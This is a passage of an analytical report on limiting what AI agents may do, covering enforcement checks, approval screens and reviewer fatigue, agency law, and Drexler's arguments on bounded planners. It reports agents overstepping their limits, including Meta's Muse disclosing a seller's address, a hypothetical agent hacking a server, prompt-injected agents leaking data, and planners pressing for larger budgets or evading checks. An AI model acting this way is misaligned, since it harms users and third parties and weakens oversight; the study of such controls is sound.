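The principal can also set the bounds for replanning in advance. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), a planning model writes an authorised plan before it sees any outside material. Where later steps depend on what the agent finds, the plan lists the tools that a revision may use, and a program rejects any revision that needs any other tool. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks with GPT-4o, this system cut successful attacks from 39% to 2%. Without attacks, it completed 51% of tasks, compared with 53% for an unprotected agent. But the list would not stop an agent from misusing a listed tool. If the survey agent may email panels for quotes, a list of tools alone would also let it email 40,000 customers.

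### What an enforcement point cannot stop

The table shows which check would stop each version of the survey example, and what the check depends on.

| What the agent tries to do | What would stop it |
|---|---|
| Email all 40,000 past customers | A limit on recipients, if all the firm's email goes through the enforcement point |
| Add 50 people to an approved email to 300 | An exact match between the approval and the call |
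| Send the approved email twice | A single-use approval |
| Send it after the firm has withdrawn approval | A check of the grant at the moment of sending, unless the agent still holds a reservation |
| Send it after the sales team has started its own campaign | A check of the premises, if the policy includes the campaign |
| Post the survey questions on a public forum | A rule on posting, if the agent's web browser goes through the enforcement point |
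| Identify a respondent by combining three permitted questions | A rule on the combination, if somebody has written one |
| Word the questions so that customers blame the price | Probably nothing, since each call looks like ordinary survey work |

Several of these checks fail if the agent has another route to the same effect. For example, xAI's plan mode blocks the editing tools but not shell commands. Podala Narasimha reduces the risk by keeping credentials away from the agent and giving it no direct connection to the systems it manages.

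An omitted fact is harder to notice because the check appears to work. In 14 of the 17 advisories, the missing fact was one that Santos-Grueiro's rules require in every policy. In the other three, such as the rewritten script, someone would have had to think to list it. The firm would also have to think to list the sales campaign, and the sales team's software would have to report when a campaign begins.

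Withdrawing permission also cannot undo what the agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang point out that its effect depends on how far the action has got. The firm can stop an email that is waiting to go out, but once the agent has handed it to an outside mailing service, the firm needs that service's help to cancel it. After customers have received the email, changing the agent's permissions does not change what they have read. If the agent has already copied customer records, blocking further access leaves the copies in place, so the firm needs separate controls on how the agent uses them.

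The loaded questions in the last row are harder still, because the harm depends on why the agent does something. An agent might run the same lookup of when 300 customers cancelled either to analyse the dates or to build a list of people for another company to approach. Later trying to send the list outside the firm would break a disclosure rule, but giving the firm's own managers a misleading report would not. Podala Narasimha accepts that a policy cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise, and leaves that to human approval and review, which cause delays and can wear reviewers out.

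## Do the people who approve plans know what they are approving?

Enforcement software refers questions it cannot settle to a person, which helps only if that person can answer them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A firm that can reject any plan its agent proposes has formal authority, but the agent has real authority if the firm knows so little about the plans that it approves all of them.

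### Why a sensible principal may approve without checking

Aghion and Tirole are economists writing about people in organisations, but their argument carries over easily:

1. A principal and an agent can choose among several plans that look alike at first. At least one of them would be very bad.
2. The agent investigates, and with probability e it learns what each plan would bring. It then proposes its own favourite.
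3. The principal investigates too, and learns the same with probability q. A principal who succeeds picks the best plan, whatever the agent proposed.
4. A principal who learns nothing does better by accepting the proposal than by choosing blindly, as long as the agent's favourites are good for the principal on average.

Suppose the best plan is worth B to the principal and the agent's favourite is worth αB on average, where α is higher the more closely their aims match. Leaving out the cost of investigating, the principal can expect to gain

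qB + (1 − q)eαB

If q = 0.2, e = 0.9 and α = 0.7, the principal really makes the choice 20% of the time. The agent makes it 72% of the time, and in the other 8% neither knows enough to act. Someone looking at the records would see only that the principal had approved every plan.

The formula also shows that the principal gains B(1 − eα) per unit increase in q from checking more carefully. With the numbers above, that is 0.37B. If the agent improves until e and α are both 0.99, the gain falls to 0.02B, so the principal has about a twentieth as much reason to check. Checking less is sensible on average, but when a good agent proposes a bad plan, probably nobody will read it closely.

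Overload and urgency also shift real authority to the agent. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. A firm that first thinks about a problem when its agent asks for approval is in much the same position.

The model mostly assumes that the agent's favourite plan never harms the principal, so it understates the risk of approving plans unread. If a good plan is worth $1,000 and a bad one costs $5,000, approving without reading makes money on average only if more than five plans in six are good. The agent may also have a reason to keep the principal uninformed. Aghion and Tirole find that when the two sides' aims differ enough, an agent may communicate less to a principal who can overrule it.

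### The keyboard sale

In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address without telling Robb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* gives the times from Robb's screenshots. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m., and at 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

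Reports of the price differ. Mint says Muse accepted $600, but the screenshots show the keyboard listed at CA$15. Robb complained of a "lowball price", which hardly fits a $600 sale if the CA$15 listing was correct. Mint also mentions a price display error, which may explain the difference.

Robb at first objected that he had never approved the arrangement. After reviewing the records with Meta, he added that he had let Muse message buyers automatically, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. Muse had offered him one-time or permanent permission, and he chose "Allow Always". The messages followed a template containing the pickup address he had entered. But he still expected Muse to ask him before it accepted any particular offer.

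The permission covered a kind of action, sending messages, but Robb was thinking about the effects of those messages. Sending a message can mean accepting an offer, disclosing an address or claiming that somebody is at home. Meta said it had found no breach of the privacy settings, but Robb could still be surprised because the setting allowed more than he thought he had agreed to. Meta promised to make the prompt clearer.

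A clearer prompt would not prevent every such problem. *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, Mediafax's Romanian summary of an Associated Press report, mentions another case in which Muse proposed a price $100 below the minimum the user had given it. Meta acknowledged that error.

### Does seeing the whole plan help?

Robb approved a standing permission without seeing a plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied what happens when people do see one. In the study, 248 participants worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers examined what changed when participants could get involved in the planning, the execution or both.

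Involvement helped people repair flawed plans and correct mistakes during execution, but it did not help them match their trust to whether the agent's result was right. He et al. think this may be because the agent's plans looked plausible even when they were wrong. Involvement was also mentally demanding, made participants less confident in their decisions, and made the plan worse in some tasks.

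The agents in this experiment were much weaker than those in use in 2026. Newer agents probably write fewer bad plans, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. The experiment also tested whether people could tell that a plan would work, not whether the plan stayed within what they had authorised.

### Do rules written in advance protect people better?

A principal could set rules beforehand instead of judging each request in a hurry. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August on 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. They supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, including email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The day's goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the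 task asked for. One was reading bank transactions to help with the trip budget.

Three groups gave permission in different ways. The first approved or refused each action. The second decided only on the actions that an AI model referred to them. The third began by writing four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

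| | Approve every action (34 people) | AI model refers some actions (44 people) | Write rules first (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules let through the most overreaching actions, about 1.4 more each than those who approved everything individually. That difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the rule writers and the group with the AI model did not. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

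The rules had little effect because participants mostly avoided deciding in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Everything the agent did with private information was overreach, so choosing "never" for that category would have blocked it all without stopping any required work, but only 10 of the 35 participants did so.

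It is unclear why people who had written rules approved so many requests. They saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", so their 67% approval rate can't be compared directly with the others. This can't explain the whole result, though, because the 40% in the first row already includes everything their "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment did not test that.

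The result for the AI model may matter more for the design of approval systems. The model referred all seven overreach actions to every participant in its group, so it missed nothing, and people still approved 46% of them. Detecting that an action is out of scope is not much use if the person who receives the warning then allows it. (The requests described each action in plain language, but did not recommend an answer.)

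Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. A principal can extend the mandate, and most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. The answers people gave Yan before the simulated day are better evidence of error. In the group that wrote rules, people received 56 requests for actions they had said they never wanted, and they approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but this suggests that an approval given in the moment is a weak guide to what a person wants.

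Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so users' satisfaction with an approval screen does not show that it protects them. The simulated day had no real consequences, and people might take more care with their own money. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among those recruited at the start.

### When each step looks harmless

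The participants in Yan's experiment could mostly tell from a request what the agent was about to do, but sometimes a request leaves out the information that matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent later asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

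Sending the file would break the user's instruction because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier, even though the agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The same thing could happen without hidden instructions if the agent forgot the restriction.

The November study compared four approval screens. Eighty volunteers each used one screen to make 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

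| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details, such as the recipient and file | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

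The fourth screen, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the original instruction, lists exactly what the agent will do, and shows the combined effect above the buttons. In the invoice example, the combined effect is that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The screen does not mark this as breaking the instruction, so the reviewer has to compare the combined effect with the instruction.

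Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising it by consequence was associated with a further fall of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Only 20 people used each screen, which is too few to establish that the fourth screen is safer than the log. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the fourth screen did no better than the log, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

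Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers may follow a confident but wrong summary instead of checking for themselves. The summaries in the experiment were correct, but real software would have to work them out. In a separate test, the monitoring software behind the screen recognised 107 of 120 violations. It wrongly cleared seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. A reviewer who relied on the summary would probably approve most of the seven. The researchers therefore want each statement to link to the recorded events behind it, and they call for an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries to see whether reviewers notice.

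The source of the text on the screen matters too. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, found that AI models acting as approvers refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's own description, and 98% when software built the description from the actual request. Human approvers may respond differently, but they can't object to a recipient that the screen leaves out. (The previous section described how software can make sure that the approved action is the one that runs.)

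### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests may start approving them out of habit, a problem known as approval fatigue. The worry is plausible, and Hossain and colleagues cite older research in which people accepted consent dialogs with little thought when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. But there is little direct evidence on how quickly approval fatigue sets in with AI agents. Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes on average and Hossain and colleagues' in about 20, and neither study measured whether people became less careful as the requests added up.

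At 33 seconds a decision, a person would have needed 39 minutes to carefully review and approve all 71 new plans in the failed file-sorting attempt described earlier. Someone who had to do that would very likely stop reading the plans.

Harmful requests are also likely to be much rarer in ordinary use than in these experiments. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful, and reviewers behave as they did with the consequence screen. Out of 10,000 requests, they would refuse about 76 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,400 of the 9,900 legitimate ones, or roughly 18 mistaken refusals for each correct one. Reviewers who noticed this would probably refuse less often, and would then miss more harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare, and want future studies to vary how often violations occur.

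A low refusal rate is hard to interpret. A firm that approves 99% of its agent's requests may have a very good agent, or its reviewers may have stopped reading the requests. The firm could find out by occasionally inserting a test request that the reviewers should refuse, as long as approving it has no real effect.

### What an approver can judge

The table lists things that the firm in the survey example might need to notice before it approves a request.

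| What the firm needs to notice | Can it tell when asked? |
|---|---|
| The email would go to 40,000 people | Yes, if the screen gives the number |
| The sales team is about to write to the same people | Yes, if the approver knows about the campaign |
| The attached report contains names that the agent copied in four steps earlier | Only if software has tracked where the contents came from |
| Three permitted questions together identify a respondent | Probably not, unless someone has looked for this in advance |
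| A cheaper panel was available, but the agent did not mention it | No, unless the approver investigates separately |

Approvers are most useful when they know something the agent doesn't, or when the question is what the firm wants. Even then, they are not very reliable. When the requests themselves showed that they broke the instructions, people using the consequence screen still approved 7 of 40.

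Asking for approval more often does not give the approver the information they lack. If the firm doesn't know how the agent built its report, it still won't know after being asked to approve the report in five parts. More requests may even make things worse, because the approver has less time to review each one. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, each extra request gives the principal another chance to use formal authority, but too many requests reduce the principal's real authority.

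Repeated requests also give a bad plan more chances. Suppose a reviewer approves a harmful request 24% of the time, and the agent responds to each refusal by asking again in a slightly different form. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of three requests gets through is

1 − 0.76³ ≈ 0.56

A reviewer who has just refused a plan may be more alert when reading the next one, or may give in and approve it. A second reviewer would help if the two made unrelated mistakes, but if both read the same incomplete screen, they will tend to miss the same things.

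Some of these decisions should not reach a person. In Hossain and colleagues' tests with two small models, letting the monitoring software block suspicious actions cut the attack success rate from 43% to 5% with one model and from 48% to 6% with the other. The software also blocked some legitimate work. The researchers suggest that software should refuse what it can recognise as forbidden, and that people should handle the cases where it lacks evidence, with a note on the screen saying what evidence is missing. This is another reason for the firm to forbid the mass email, because an instruction to ask first would leave the decision to whoever happens to read the request.

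## What does the law of agency say about acts beyond an approval?

A principal who approves a plan without seeing everything it permits may have to pay for something they never agreed to. The law of agency is the set of rules courts have long applied to this problem when the agent is a person, such as an employee or a broker. Under these rules, whether the agent was allowed to do something and whether the principal owes outsiders for it are separate questions, and they often have different answers.

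The usual starting point in the United States is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). A restatement is a summary of court-made law by legal experts. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. To see how its rules work, suppose at first that the survey agent is a human employee.

### What the employee may do

Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority to do something if, at the time, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. OpenCasebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, reproduces the fuller rule in section 2.02. Actual authority covers what the principal has stated or implied, and also acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Lawyers call authority for these extra acts implied authority. For example,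 someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy fuel on the principal's behalf, even if nobody mentioned fuel.

Implied authority does not cover everything attached to a permitted act. OpenCasebook cites a 2018 case in which a lawyer who handled a client's tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement (a promise to settle disputes outside court) as part of a hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it.

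In the survey example, buying the missing responses from a second panel at the same price is clearly an incidental act. The mass email is a harder case, because asking former customers is an obvious way to find out why they left, and the firm gave the employee an email account. But the email was unnecessary, since another panel could supply the responses, and it went to thousands of people who had not signed up to answer questions. A reasonable employee would probably have doubted that the firm wanted this, so a court would probably find no actual authority. The answer could well be different if the firm had let the same employee email past customers for years. The email would clearly be unauthorised under the written mandate, which forbids contacting people who have not signed up for surveys.

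This test is close to reading the approval as a purpose, but it is stricter. The employee must reasonably believe that the firm would want the act itself, not just that the act would help achieve the goal. The test also puts some of the risk of vague wording on the firm. If the employee knows what the firm meant by an instruction, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the employee's position would take it to mean, so the firm cannot rely on a limit it never communicated.

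Under Section 3.09, actual authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose the approved panel has just announced that its members' answers were stolen. The written mandate still permits the purchase, but an employee who has read the announcement should probably conclude that the firm would want to hear about it first. If so, the authority to buy from that panel has lapsed, even though nobody amended the mandate. The rule therefore applies when a premise that nobody thought to list has failed, as long as the agent has reason to know of the failure.

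An employee who goes further than this breaches a duty under Section 8.09, which requires agents to act only within their actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. The section contains no exception for acts that turn out well, so an employee who sent the email without authority would have breached the duty even if the firm was pleased with the answers.

Under section 3.15, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If an employee's mandate allowed subagents only to analyse responses, and the employee hired a freelancer to buy them, the employee would be responsible to the employer for the freelancer's purchases.

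### What the firm owes to outsiders

Apparent authority, defined in section 2.03, depends on what an outsider reasonably believes, not on what the agent believes. If something the principal said or did leads the outsider to reasonably believe the agent has authority, the agent can commit the principal even to a deal the principal had forbidden.

Suppose the mass email includes the $10 voucher offer from the earlier example, and 400 past customers reply. The firm gave the employee an account that sends messages in its name, and a $10 voucher is an ordinary offer for a firm to make. The customers could not have known about the $2,000 limit. They could probably hold the firm to the offer, which would cost it $4,000, twice its budget.

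The firm's own conduct matters here because an employee cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. If the employee had sent the offer from a new address the firm didn't know about, the customers' case would be much weaker. They could still recover if the firm found out and stayed silent. Under section 2.05, a principal can be liable to people who act on a false belief about an agent's authority if it knows they may do so and does not take reasonable steps to correct the belief.

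The table applies these rules to five acts by a human employee, under a mandate that sets the $2,000 limit and forbids contacting customers.

| What the employee does | Actual authority? | Can the outsider hold the firm to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 380 responses from an approved panel at $3 each | Yes | Yes |
| Buys them at $5 each, taking total spending to $2,260 | No | Probably, if the panel did not know about the limit |
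| Makes the same $5 purchase after the firm has told the panel about the limit | No | Probably not |
| Offers past customers a $10 voucher | No | Probably |
| Offers past customers a $10,000 voucher | No | Probably not, since few people would reasonably believe it |

A private limit therefore binds the employee but may not protect the firm. The second and third purchases differ only in what the panel knows.

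An English court reached a similar conclusion about a human signatory in 2026, according to Legal 500's *Who Can Bind Your Business?* (2026). An employee of Shapoorji Pallonji Mideast had signed an indemnity (a promise to cover another company's losses) for a construction project. When the other side claimed under it, the company argued that he had no authority to sign. The court found that he had actual authority, and added that his apparent authority would have bound the company even if it had not delegated authority to him internally.

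The same distinction applies when the firm withdraws permission. Under section 3.10, the withdrawal takes effect once the employee has notice of it. But under section 3.11, apparent authority continues until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe the employee is authorized. A firm that stops its employee halfway through a series of purchases should therefore tell the panel as well.

Most of the 40,000 recipients have no contract with the firm, so apparent authority is of little use to them. They would complain that the email itself wronged them, perhaps by breaching their privacy. Section 7.07 makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. An act is outside that scope only if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The emails were meant to serve the firm's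 purpose, so the firm could be liable for any wrong committed by sending them, even though it had not authorised them.

### What changes if the firm uses the answers

A principal can also accept an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called ratification. Section 4.01, as quoted by the American Law Institute, defines ratification as affirming an earlier act so that it takes effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it.

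The firm has to know what it is accepting. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal with full knowledge of the relevant events. If the employee reports only that 500 people responded, and the firm assumes they all came from panels, the firm does not ratify anything by using the report. If the firm knows about the email and the vouchers and still uses the answers in its pricing review, it looks much more like a principal that has affirmed the act. It would then struggle to keep the answers while refusing to honour the vouchers that produced them.

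Benefiting from someone's unlawful message does not by itself make a company liable for it. The American Law Institute describes a Ninth Circuit case in which a marketing company sent an unauthorised text message advertisement and the plaintiff claimed that five other companies had ratified it. The court held that a company cannot ratify an act by somebody who was not its agent. The firm in the survey example could not easily use that defence, because its employee was working for it and writing in its name.

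### When the agent is software

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. Kleinberger's textbook (2011) concludes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent. On this view, an AI agent has no actual authority in the legal sense and no duty to stay within it, but its user may still be responsible for what it does.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for US states, takes the main alternative approach of treating software as a tool. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. Massachusetts is among the states that have enacted the section, in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*. The drafters explain that a tool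 has no will of its own, so its user is generally responsible for the results. The intention that a contract needs comes from how people program and use the machine.

The tool approach could leave a firm more exposed than the law of agency does. Customers dealing with a human employee have to show that they reasonably believed the employee had authority, but an offer made through a tool counts as the firm's own act, so the firm needs some other ground, such as the law of mistake, to avoid being bound. The Act lets a customer who makes an error while dealing with a firm's software undo the transaction if the software gave no chance to correct the error, provided the customer reports it promptly and has not benefited. It has no special rule for a firm whose software makes the error.

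In 1999 the drafters were thinking of programs that stay within preset instructions, such as one that orders goods when stock information falls within certain parameters. They also foresaw software that could learn and devise new instructions, and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. A planner that rewrites its own steps is close to the software they foresaw, so the question they left to courts now needs an answer.

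The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting in July 2024. Like the American text, it has no force until a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the accompanying guide that article 7 lets the parties agree in advance who an automated action is attributed to. Without such an agreement, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome is unexpected.

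An optional provision, article 8, softens the result. The other party cannot rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The $10,000 voucher would probably meet both conditions. The $10 voucher would fail the second, since nothing about it would make a customer suspicious. The first condition may become harder to meet as evidence about agents accumulates. A firm that has read that agents overstep in about a fifth of test runs would find it harder to argue that it could not have expected overstepping, though it might still argue this about a particular act.

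Parties can set limits by contract without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* describes standard clauses that the institute and UNCITRAL are drafting for businesses to put in their own contracts. The firm and the panel could agree, for example, that an order above $1,000 counts only once a person at the firm confirms it. The panel would then have accepted a limit that had been private to the firm. A signed payment mandate has some of the same effect, because the shop can see the limit before it accepts the order.

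### Rulings and guidance so far

The best-known case began when Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a traveller, Jake Moffatt, that he could book at full price and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. According to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own words. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. The decision fits the tool approach, but it came from a low-level tribunal and concerned a chatbot's wrong answer, not a planner that had broken its user's instructions.

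Commentary in 2026 is mostly consistent with this. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers as passing the cost of chatbots' invented answers to the businesses that use them. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* warns that even if a company proves its chatbot had no authority, the customer may still have a claim for having been misled, or a legal right that the chatbot's answer interfered with.

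The law is less settled when an agent harms somebody who never dealt with its user. A working group convened by a Singapore government agency published a discussion paper on such cases in May 2026. In an example The Business Times takes from the group's work, a woman tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it, and other people's personal information leaks. The agent's reasoning shows it would normally have checked with her, but it decided she was asleep and the class might fill up.

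There is no contract here, so neither model statute helps the people whose information leaked. If a human employee had done this to serve an employer's purpose, the employer could be liable without having been careless. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims would have to show that the woman, the developer or another company in the chain failed to take reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties. In that case, everyone in the chain could be careful and the victims would still bear the loss. Nealon, in *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*, calls the courts' guidance on liability uncertain and advises companies to examine their agents' permissions and technical limits.

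### Agency law as a design, and what it lacks

Several rules in the law of agency would make good specifications for AI agents, even if that law does not apply to software. According to Huang, the legal scholar Noam Kolt thinks AI agents pose an agency problem unlike earlier ones, and Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark on the Restatement's definition of agency. An agent designed around section 3.09 of the Restatement would stop when events suggested that the principal had changed their mind. Section 8.06 is useful for designing approval screens. It requires a human agent who wants consent to something otherwise disloyal, such as taking a benefit from a supplier, to disclose every material fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. An AI agent held to that standard for all its requests would have to mention the cheaper panel it had decided not to use.

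But these rules rely heavily on what a reasonable person would understand. A judge can decide that afterwards, with evidence from both sides, whereas the agent has to decide before it acts. It is also unclear what would count as a reasonable belief for software. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when an automated system acts, and left the matter to judges.

The more serious objection is that the law's duties need someone who can be penalized for breaching them. An employee who breaks section 8.09 can lose their job or face a claim for the firm's losses, and knows this beforehand. An AI agent has no money and can't be sued. If the planner were "responsible" for its subagents, as section 3.15 makes people, the firm would still have nobody to collect from. The firm may have a claim against the company that supplied the agent. UNCITRAL's model law leaves such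 claims untouched, but they depend on the supplier's contract and on whether the product was at fault.

If the survey agent promises $4,000 in vouchers, the firm will probably have to pay the customers and may be unable to recover the money from anyone, whereas it would have had a claim against a human employee who exceeded the same private limit. A private limit on a software agent therefore does little to protect the firm unless the agent follows it, an enforcement point applies it, or the people the agent deals with know about it.

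## Would a highly capable planner treat the limits as binding?

When current agents exceed a private limit, they often seem to have forgotten or misread it. A far more capable planner would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it would also be better at finding ways to have a limit raised, reinterpreted or bypassed. Most arguments about which effect would be stronger predate the agents described so far and rely on reasoning about hypothetical planners, with very few experiments.

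### Drexler's case for bounded tasks

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that a system could be far more intelligent than any person and still have no use for extra power. Eric Drexler, an engineer who was then at the University of Oxford, makes the case in three steps:

1. People can apply any level of intelligence to almost any goal, including one of limited scope and duration.
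2. Gaining resources or influence mostly pays off later, so in a short task it would be wasted effort. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence in front of it, and more intelligence would not change that.
3. Developers keep the systems that do their tasks well and cheaply, so development tends to remove activity that does not help with the task.

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) turned this into a way of organising work. Several AI models propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose among them. Separate agents then carry out bounded tasks with schedules and budgets, while other models monitor the results. In the survey example, one model might propose the panel, a second might warn that it may be too small, and a third would buy the responses. These are roles, and a very capable model could fill any of them. The planning models do not carry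 out their plans, and the firm discards most of the plans. The buyer has $2,000 and ten days, and has no say over either limit. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler adds that finishing an assignment on time and on budget is not an open-ended objective, and that doing it better means using fewer resources.

The arrangement fails if the models cooperate against the firm. Drexler thinks this is easy to prevent by using many models with different training and information, assigning some of them to find fault with the others, and starting each problem without memory of the last. That seems plausible, but a firm that used one company's model for every role would lose much of the protection.

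*The Resource Frame*, an essay Drexler revised in January 2026, argues only that some arrangements keep capable systems within bounds, and accepts that this one leaves some failures unaddressed. He thinks critics have the harder job because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous. This is a fair point about what is possible, but a firm needs to know whether the particular agent it uses is safe.

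### Pressure for a larger budget

Some commenters on Drexler's post were not convinced, and one objected that people can give a single agent a time limit and a budget too. The survey agent has both, so these limits cannot be what makes separate roles safer. If separate roles do help, it is because the agent that would benefit from a larger budget does not also choose the plan and report on the results.

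Another commenter argued that the system would be under immense pressure to get a larger budget even if each of its parts were mostly well behaved. Suppose the firm tries ten planning models and every few months replaces the ones whose reports it likes least. A report based on $3,000 of research will usually be better than one based on $2,000, so the firm will tend to keep the models that request more money. After a few rounds, most of the remaining models will request more, even if none of them has money as a goal in itself.

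Drexler had described something similar in 2019. He expected AI systems to acquire resources by providing services that people value, and he called this a tropism, by analogy with a plant growing towards the light. He also wrote that researchers needed to study how groups of AI services might come to behave like a single agent without anyone intending it.

A third commenter replied that there is enormous pressure against deception, because it leaves a record and people stop using a model once they catch it deceiving them. This may well discourage lying, but it would do little to enforce the budget, since a model that honestly asks for another $1,000 isn't deceiving anyone.

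Choosing between plans also gives the firm little control over what they contain. Picking one plan out of eight conveys three bits of information about what the firm wants, since 2³ = 8, and picking one out of a thousand conveys about ten. A detailed plan contains thousands of bits, so the planning models determine nearly all of it. The firm could convey more by explaining what it dislikes about each plan.

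### Three places to put a limit

Whether a planner gains from a larger budget depends on where the limit sits.

The firm could put the limit in the planner's goal, for example by asking for "a good report that costs at most $2,000". Spending $2,100 would then count as failure, so the planner would have its own reason to stay within the limit. But that reason applies only to the limit as written. If the goal counts only the panel's charges, free help from the firm's analysts looks like a good way to save money. A planner that cares about the $2,000 limit for its own sake might also resist the firm lowering it to $1,500.

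The firm could instead make the limit a rule about which plans the planner may choose. The planner then looks for the plan that produces the best report among those that cost $2,000 or less. It never knowingly exceeds the limit, but staying within the limit is not one of its goals, and a higher limit would help it produce a better report.

An external limit is different again because it doesn't depend on the planner accepting it. A payment card that stops working at $2,000 is a fact about the planner's surroundings, like a shop's closing time. A capable planner will take it into account, and may look for a shop that takes another form of payment.

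These can work together, since a planner with no wish to get around an external limit puts much less strain on it.

### What is a higher limit worth?

The incentive is easiest to calculate when the limit is a rule about which plans to choose. Suppose a report based on B dollars of research is worth

V(B) = 10,000(1 − e^(−B/1000))

dollars to the planner's goal. The first dollars matter most, and the value approaches $10,000 but never reaches it. At the firm's limit of $2,000, the report is worth about $8,647. The value of one more dollar is the slope of the curve,

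V′(B) = 10e^(−B/1000)

which is about 1.35 when B = 2,000. Economists call this the shadow price of the limit. Here it means that raising the limit by a dollar improves the goal by about $1.35.

If the limit rose to $3,000, the report would be worth $9,502, or $855 more. The firm would refuse to pay $1,000 for that gain. But if the planner's goal includes only the quality of the report, the planner gains $855, and anything that makes the firm 10 percentage points more likely to agree to the increase is worth about $86 to the planner.

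Most of this incentive disappears if the planner's goal also counts the money it spends. The planner then maximises V(B) − B, which is highest where the slope of V is 1, at about $2,303. Spending the extra $303 would improve its goal by only about $51 after costs. A firm can easily make the mistake of leaving costs out of the goal when it has already set a limit and thinks the limit takes care of them.

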